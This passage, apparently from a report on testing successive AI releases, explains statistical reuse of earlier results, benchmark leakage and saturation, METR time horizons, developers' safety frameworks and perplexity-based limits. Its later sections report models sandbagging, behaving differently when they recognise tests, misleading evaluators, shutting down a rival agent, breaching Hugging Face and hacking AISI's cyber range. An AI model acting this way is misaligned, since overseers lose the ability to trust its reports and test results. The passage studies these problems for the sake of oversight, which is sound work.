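This measure of success is generous, because a project counted even if users rejected most of what it offered. One project on urban combat tried 128 items and kept 32, including ladders and knee pads, for further evaluation. DarkStar and Outrider were not among the 24, so the figure of 21 doesn't give a success rate for the whole programme.

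Some demonstration projects started too early. A floating causeway failed because its designers had not prepared it for real sea conditions, and the project ended without a demonstration. Other projects impressed users, but it was hard to find a buyer for the equipment, especially when several armed services would use it and no single one wanted to pay. The Air Force showed no interest in Predator until the Joint Staff ordered it to take the aircraft, and it was also reluctant to fund Global Hawk.

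GAO's most serious criticism was that the utility judgements were uneven. For some projects, the auditors found no written assessment. GAO recommended specific criteria for every technology, and the Pentagon generally agreed.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Two successful drones and two unsuccessful ones are too few to show which method leads to better decisions. No one tested the methods against each other by buying one group of drones after a demonstration and a similar group after a full operational test. Weak reliability was also common outside the demonstration programme. Seven of the 14 systems on which DOT&E sent reports to Congress in fiscal 2004 were not operationally suitable. Global Hawk might have had similar trouble even if the Air Force had bought it in the traditional way.

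War makes the users' verdict harder to interpret. A commander hunting for a few people in a country the size of Texas will accept an aircraft that crashes often, particularly when it has no crew aboard. The same commander might reject it in peacetime, when repair bills compete with other spending. Urgent demand also weakens the influence of testing. DOT&E later reported that Predator's larger successor, the MQ-9, went to a war zone before any dedicated operational test.

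The drones also changed slowly enough for old findings to stay useful. Five years passed between Predator's first flights over Bosnia and its formal test, and ice on the wings was a danger throughout. An AI developer may take only weeks to fix a fault that users complained about, and may introduce another in the same release. After five years, a buyer would be testing a model many generations newer than the one the first users judged.

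## Reusing evidence from earlier releases

When release 5 arrives, the depot will already have test results for releases 3 and 4, months of refiled reports, and complaints from mechanics who used those releases on busy shifts. This evidence is about different models, but testers will want to reuse it because gathering as much about release 5 would take months, and by then the developer might be offering release 7.

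Once a version is in service, it is used in weather and on missions that nobody would have scheduled for a test. *Combining Information in Staged Development*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2006 report, suggests that testers use the record of this service to see which conditions made no difference, how failure rates change with age, and how much results vary from trial to trial. Even when the old average no longer holds, testers need the variation to work out how many new trials to run. The committee found that Pentagon testers already did some of this informally, but not routinely.

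Field records have gaps, though, because mechanics miss some errors and pilots avoid some hazards. If pilots have learned to keep a drone out of icy cloud, its flight record will look reassuring but won't show how the drone performs in ice.

### Rain, darkness and a new camera

*Combining Information for Test Design with Staged Development*, an appendix to the same report, shows how to keep one part of an old result and doubt another. Testers have tried a system in sun and rain, by day and by night. Suppose they measured the distance at which its crew could recognise a vehicle. A simple model of the results is:

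Y = β₀ + β₁ × rain + β₂ × night + ε

Here Y is the distance, "rain" is 1 in rain and 0 in sun, and "night" is 1 at night and 0 by day. β₀ is the average distance on a sunny day, β₁ is the change due to rain, β₂ is the change due to darkness, and ε is chance variation.

The next version adds night vision, which engineers expect to change β₂ a lot and β₁ very little. In a Bayesian analysis, testers start with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value is, and update it with new results. For rain, they can use the old estimate and its margin of error as the prior. For darkness, they can keep the old estimate but widen the margin, or start again with a prior that favours no particular value. Most of the new trials should compare night with day, because testers know least about the effect of darkness.

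Reusing old results can greatly reduce the number of new trials needed. Suppose testers can run 40 new trials and already have 100 daytime trials of the old version, in a similar mix of weather. If they ignore the old trials, they will run 20 by day and 20 by night. If σ is the spread of results from trial to trial, the standard error of the night effect is σ√(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32σ. If they trust the old daytime results, they can run all 40 trials at night, and the standard error falls to σ√(1/40 + 1/100), or about 0.19σ. Without the old results, they would need about 114 new trials to reach the same standard error.

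The example assumes that rain reduces the crew's distance by the same amount at night as by day. But raindrops may scatter the light that the new camera needs, so the system could do much worse on rainy nights than the separate effects of rain and darkness would suggest. The appendix advises testers who suspect such an interaction to set aside some trials for it. A few daytime trials would also be wise, in case the new equipment hinders the crew.

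AI testers can use this approach for a confined change, such as one to the depot's link to the parts database, but retraining the model could change every coefficient.

### How much release 4 should count

Suppose release 5 is a retrained model, and a senior mechanic has time to check its answers on only 40 new reports. Release 5 sorts 36 of them correctly, or 90%. Release 4 sorted 152 of 200 correctly, or 76%. How accurate is release 5?

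A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding one correct and one incorrect report to the results. Testers can then choose a weight, w, between 0 and 1 for the old reports:

estimate = (1 + 36 + 152w) / (2 + 40 + 200w)

Statisticians call this a power prior. With w = 0 the testers ignore release 4, and with w = 1 they treat its reports as if release 5 had sorted them.

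| Weight of old reports | Old reports count as | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval | Probability that release 5 meets the 90% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 reports | 88% | 77% to 96% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 20 reports | 84% | 74% to 92% | about 9% |
| 1 | 200 reports | 78% | 73% to 83% | under 0.1% |

Full borrowing gives the narrowest interval, but it relies on the assumption that retraining changed nothing. The new results already cast doubt on that assumption, because if the two releases were equally accurate, their scores would differ by 14 points or more only about 5% of the time.

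A weight of a tenth looks arbitrary, but testers can derive one from how much releases usually change. If accuracy typically shifts by τ from one release to the next, old results are worth roughly this many new reports:

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)/n + τ²)

where p is the old accuracy and n is the number of old reports. With p = 0.76 and n = 200, a typical shift of nine points makes the old reports worth about 20 new ones, which is a weight of a tenth. With a typical shift of six points, they are worth about 40.

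The formula also shows that if accuracy typically shifts by nine points between releases, even 20,000 field reports on release 4 are worth only about 22 reports on release 5, because they measure release 4's accuracy very precisely but release 5's only roughly.

The depot shouldn't borrow at all when it compares release 5 with release 4. Counting release 4's reports as evidence about release 5 pulls the two estimates together and hides the difference the testers are looking for.

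### Who chooses the weight

Anyone who chooses the weight after seeing the results can push the estimate in the direction they want. Release 5 did well, so its developer would want no borrowing. If it had sorted only 24 of the 40 reports correctly, the developer would have wanted full borrowing, which would have raised the estimate from 60% to 73%. The *Combining Information in Staged Development* chapter warns that these methods offer "considerable opportunities for abuse" and calls for oversight and proper documentation.

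The depot should let someone who understands what the developer changed, but gains nothing from a pass, choose the weight. That person should write down the weight and the reasons for it before anyone runs release 5. The report should show the results at that weight, with no borrowing, and with full borrowing. If the decision is the same in all three cases, nobody needs to argue about the weight. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the tool meets 90% would reject release 5 at every weight in the table. If the decision had depended on the weight, marking more reports would have been the best response.

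After several releases, the depot can check the weights it gave to old results against what happened. If estimates based partly on those results keep missing by ten points, the depot has been giving them too much weight.

### A simulated network that one release never broke

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a result that could not reasonably have been predicted from an older model's performance. AISI had spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest hacking test so far. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the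 two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, with one more cut short by an unrelated fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12.

Suppose Sol had failed 12 times (the number is invented) and testers used those failures to predict GPT-6 Astra's results. Starting from a uniform prior and counting the failures in full, they would have put the chance of 11 successes in a row at about one in 2.5 million. If they had given each failure a tenth of its full weight, the chance would have been about one in 110, and if they had ignored the failures, one in 12. Discounting the old results would have made their prediction much less wrong, though the successes would still have surprised them.

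In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a computer with network access but no login details. They had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's systems. AISI had not planted a route for them to find, and it had switched off their safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and ageing equipment that most companies have.

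A router was also misconfigured, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the computers at the edge of the network. This error matters a great deal for judging whether the models can break into a hardened network from outside, but less for comparing releases, provided that Sol had the same access.

AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of the two models' abilities and says they support OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both. But testers can't apply the results unchanged to the public versions, which have safeguards, or to a company with an alert security team.

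Fairly small improvements in each step can take a model from almost always failing a long task to usually succeeding. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it will finish about 1% of its attacks (0.8^20). If it completes each step 99% of the time, it will finish 82%. This is only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step, but it fits the results of shorter tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on individual skills. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

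Testers could therefore have reused the old evasion result almost unchanged, while the old Zero Energy result was useless. They need to weight old results separately for each ability, as with rain and darkness. For dangerous abilities, they should also be slower to reuse a model's old failures than its old successes. If they wrongly assume that a model still can't break into a network, they may take no precautions, whereas the opposite mistake leads to unnecessary ones.

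### Borrowing a trend instead of a score

Testers who expect steady improvement can assume that a new release will continue the trend rather than repeat the last score. This is usually a better guess, but a single release can still score far above or below the trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into a single index and drew a trend through the scores since early 2025. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A company that had planned its defences by the trend would have expected a score as high as Mythos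 Preview's around November 2026.

Some people saw no large difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because Anthropic had produced two versions called Mythos Preview and some published tests used the earlier, weaker one. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that on an easier AISI network the newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in three. Ten attempts are too few to establish that difference on their own, but Epoch found a clear gap across its whole index. Pooling results by product name would have mixed the two versions.

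Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws, for which it had only field data. 21 organisations together recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use for this work, so much of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. To separate the two effects, testers would have to give old and new models the same code and budget.

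### How tests wear out

The other reason people missed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was that both scored near the top of several tests, which left little room for the better model to score higher. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed the difference. ExploitBench was useful for only months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog.

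A saturated test can still catch regressions, because a score that falls from 100% to 93% is worth investigating. Testers can also record time and cost, which may differ between models with the same score. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests also become less useful when their questions or answers get into training data. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programmers, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The projects published the correct fixes, so a model may have been trained on them. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value for this reason. OpenAI had also audited some of the automatic checks that decide whether a fix works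 and found that many rejected correct solutions.

Those two faults make each other worse. Suppose 10 of 100 problems have checks that accept only the original programmer's exact approach. An excellent model that has never seen the answers might score 90 and be passed over for a weaker one that scores 95 because it has memorised them.

Testers can correct for faulty problems if they know roughly how many there are. In its Mythos review, Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score on one test because about 5% of the test's descriptions were too vague. On another, it used 65% because the test's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in the required way. Without the second correction, a model that had solved every solvable problem would appear to have about a third of the test left.

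### Keeping tests secret and fresh

The usual defence against leakage is a test set that developers never see, which the Pentagon requires for the AI systems its manual covers. The test set is harder to keep secret when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because every test sends the questions there. The buyer can run the model on its own machines, or ask for a contract that forbids the supplier from storing the questions or training on them.

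Scores also leak information. A developer who submits 20 variants and learns the exact score of each can keep the changes that raised the score without reading a single question. Testers can limit this by reporting only pass or fail and by holding back some questions for the final decision.

Fresh questions help because a model can't have trained on events after its training ended. The post by noze reports that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned the old flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Running an older model on both versions would help distinguish these explanations. If the older model's score also drops sharply on flaws that are new to both models, the new set is probably harder, though the older model may also have seen the old flaws in training.

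### Anchor tasks

Scores from a new test can't be compared directly with scores from the old one. If release 5 scores 90% on the old reports and release 6 scores 72% on new ones, the tool may have become worse, or the new reports may be harder. Testers can find out which by including some old tasks, called anchors, in the new test.

Suppose 50 of the 200 reports in the depot's new test come from the old one. Release 4 correctly sorted 38 of those 50 anchors. Release 6 correctly sorted 45 of them and 99 of the 150 new reports, for a total of 144 out of 200, or 72%. Release 6 did better than release 4 on the anchors, so the new reports are probably harder, which would explain its lower overall score.

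The testers can also estimate how release 4 would have done on the new reports, using item response theory, a method from school examinations. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

On the anchors, release 4 scored 76% (log-odds of 1.15) and release 6 scored 90% (2.20). On the new reports, release 6 scored 66% (0.66), so those reports are harder than the anchors by 2.20 − 0.66 = 1.54. Release 4's expected log-odds on them are therefore 1.15 − 1.54 = −0.39, or about 40% correct. Adding its 38 correct anchors gives roughly 98 out of 200, or 49%. By this estimate, release 6's 72% is a large improvement.

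The estimate is rough, though, because there are only 50 anchors. The 95% interval for release 4's accuracy on the new reports runs from about 17% to 69%. If the depot still has a working copy of release 4, it would do better to run that copy on the new reports. Anchors are also the tasks most likely to leak, because they stay in use longest. If release 6 had been trained on them, it would look more able than it is, and the new reports would look harder than they are.

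### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that lets testers add longer tasks as models improve and still compare old and new models. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then records which tasks a model completes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve for each model, relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

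*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's latest figures in November. Time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the curve's position. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

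Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled people's time. One attempt at a 27-hour task takes a skilled person most of a working week, and METR needs successful attempts to measure how long the task takes. People are also becoming a less useful yardstick. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

METR has also added open-ended work, which computers can't score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for one task, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. These scores depend on a few experts' judgement, so they are harder to compare from year to year than a count of programs that run.

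The choice of tasks affects even the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared an older set of tasks with an enlarged one. The doubling time over the whole period was about 196 days with either set, but for models since 2023 it was 165 days with the older set and 131 with the enlarged one.

Time horizons are also an uneven scale of AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) applied item response theory to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

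The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon would become 12 or 62 hours.

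Time horizons measured on test tasks are also much longer than results at work would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate without help on real research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. That conclusion goes too far if the chart is read as a measure of tidy, checkable tasks, but a manager who handed over three days of ordinary office work because of a 27-hour horizon would be disappointed.

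The trend is still useful for planning tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6-fold in five months, the time AISI took to build Zero Energy. A team that designs a test to be slightly too hard for today's best model should expect it to be too easy by the time it is ready.

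## Capability thresholds in frontier AI

An AI model that reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, may have to wait for release while its developer adds safeguards, whereas a weapon that reaches its requirement threshold can go to the troops.

Testing for weapon-making skills also changes which error is more dangerous. The public is hurt if the developer misses an ability the model has, whereas mechanics at the depot are hurt if the sorting tool is credited with an ability it lacks. A weapon contractor gains from test conditions in which its system does well, but an AI developer in a hurry gains from a test in which the model does badly. The developer can keep the score low without cheating, by no longer trying new prompts once it is comfortably low.

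A careful tester presumes that a model has a dangerous ability until there is evidence that it doesn't, just as a careful buyer presumes that a parachute is bad until a test shows otherwise.

### What the frameworks require

Developers publish their thresholds in documents known as safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
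|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the whole process through connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
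| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI previously had four levels, starting at low. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

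Anthropic has changed its framework more radically. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. After earlier revisions, Anthropic (2026) substantially rewrote the policy in February. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and rules for regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

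Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that version 3 dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions aggressively. These sacrifices are real, but a company that delays a model voluntarily can decide differently next time, and outsiders couldn't then say it had broken a promise.

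Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) before releasing the model externally. Google DeepMind (2025) extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research. It also runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

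Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, raised a security standard, and merged the section on AI research with the one on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels and the security standard but found the section on governance thin, noting that the company still relies mainly on its own judgement.

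The companies also have separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, including some for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas in the Preparedness Framework. Calvin objected that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. To understand what a developer has promised about a model, a reader therefore needs to know which document the promise is in.

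### Two biology verdicts

Anthropic has a lower biology threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In the September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

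The lower threshold is easier to handle, because a developer who isn't sure can assume the model has crossed it and add the safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the equivalent threshold. If the assumption is wrong, the model will refuse some biologists' legitimate questions, which is annoying but tolerable.

Anthropic had to justify its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the higher threshold. This conclusion matters because approved biomedical organisations can use the model with fewer biology safeguards than its generally available counterpart, Fable 5.2. Testers can't check directly whether a model could help someone create a new pathogen, since the experiment would create the danger. They have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods, plans that experts mark, or work with harmless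 organisms. If a model fails at something that every route to a weapon requires, testers have good grounds to conclude that it couldn't help someone make one, but if it passes all the substitute tests, they have to rely on expert judgement.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict in November but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in capability. Success on AISI's Zero Energy network did jump suddenly, which supports his doubt, at least for hacking.

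### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached a Critical level in cybersecurity, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It was the company's first Critical cybersecurity rating for any model. OpenAI concluded that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AISI's network test later supported the rating.

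OpenAI was right to announce its suspicion before it had proof. If it had waited until September to take precautions, employees might have spent weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

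OpenAI's framework was less ready than the testers, because the 2025 version had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. In it, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had set those standards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was already built. A company that writes a standard after building the model it applies to will be tempted to write one that the model can meet.

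OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, but the rating substantially changed how the company had to build and release it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its release. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

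### What thirty failures prove

Suppose testers ask a model 30 times to break into a particular system, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The highest success rate that would still give such a run a 5% chance is:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The model could therefore succeed 9.5% of the time and still produce this result. An intruder can keep trying, and ten independent attempts with such a model would include at least one success 63% of the time (1 − 0.905^10 ≈ 0.63).

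| Attempts the intruder can make | Highest chance of at least one success that 30 failures leave open | Failures in a row needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 59 |
| 10 | 63% | 585 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 5,841 |

In hacking, an intruder can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked and can let the model retry overnight. Ten attempts would cost less than $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy. A developer could also afford the 585 test runs, which would cost about $98,000. In biology, a failed attempt may waste weeks in a laboratory without revealing which step went wrong, so a malicious user will get fewer attempts. But each test trial takes just as long, so a tester who needs people in a laboratory will struggle to run even 59.

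The attempts may not be independent. If a model always fails because it misunderstands one protocol, it won't succeed on the tenth try, and the table overstates the danger. But all 30 trials used one system, and a model that can't break into that system may easily break into another.

### Getting the model to do its best

The 9.5% limit applies only to the set-up that the testers used. If they gave the model one hour per attempt and it needed three, even 5,841 failures would not show whether it could succeed in three. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing time and extra training. Testers also need a version without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer a question about explosives gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer.

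A model can have an ability long before anyone finds a way to elicit it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-4 as already able to make productive use of written step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI later developed training methods to bring out that ability, which led to today's reasoning models. Testers who used ordinary prompts on GPT-4 in 2023 would have underestimated what a model of that kind could eventually do.

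Testers can check whether they have stopped too early in two ways, either of which is more informative than another hundred runs of the same prompt. They can keep doubling the computing time. If the score rises each time, they haven't found the model's limit. They can also give the model to a second team with its own tools. If that team gets a much higher score, the first result largely measured the first team's skill.

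In February 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" on this test, enough to undermine confidence in the result, and had no alternative test. Mowshowitz recommended assuming that future models have the ability, which is the right default when a test can't exclude it.

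A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If such a sample contained no cases, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. But this limit would apply only to sandbagging that the examining model can recognise, and a capable model that was hiding an ability would probably not reveal it in its written reasoning.

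### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is in a test, for example because a company's files are too tidy or an obstacle looks planted. In tests of ability, this makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. A model that fails might lack the ability or might have held back.

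Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret, because a model may behave well or badly only because it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model goes through 100 invented scenarios in which it could disable its monitoring. It recognises 80 as tests and behaves well in all of them. It takes the other 20 for real work and misbehaves in two. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 2%, but the rate in the scenarios it took for real work is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 32% because there were so few. Testers also seldom know which scenarios a model believed, since it may not mention its suspicions.

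Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what they are supposed to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models' beliefs about a test's purpose may help explain the gap. For instance, a model that thinks a scenario is testing its persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

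Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing releases. They are less useful for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that depends on the absolute rate. If every model's test result is wrong by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same, but a model could still be placed on the wrong side of the threshold.

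OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Testers can build some scenarios from records of real work and compare the results with monitoring data from real use. But if a model is dangerous, that data comes too late to be the first reliable measurement.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that its staff used. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese trade-press article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, published by ITmedia. In deliberately extreme tests, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic also considered that a model might show abilities under pressure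 that ordinary benchmarks miss.

In October METR, the nonprofit that produces the time-horizon estimates, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

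METR's reason for agreement, that AI systems have limited ability, holds only for a short time. An evaluator can recheck safeguards a year later, but a judgement based on limited ability requires keeping track of what AI systems can do as they improve. METR estimates that time horizons double in under four months, so a judgement made in July needed checking again before the end of the year. The evidence for limited ability also has all the weaknesses of a long run of failures.

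Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of that report would therefore have overestimated the one protection that could have caught a dangerous model after the tests missed it.

### A limit on general capability

Each threshold so far concerns a danger that someone anticipated. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on general capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that developers should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

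The suggested yardstick, from Pachocki's essay, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, testers record the probability that the model gave to it, and then average the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

The loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

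That uncertainty is the best argument for the proposal. Tests for particular abilities miss those nobody has imagined and soon stop being useful, whereas loss has remained informative since the earliest GPT models. Developers can also measure loss before they train a model to use tools or write programs, when stopping is easier. Pachocki wants them to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models.

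Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures with which Kaplan compared loss and a general capability index:

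| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz made a similar point about a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so a developer tracking only loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

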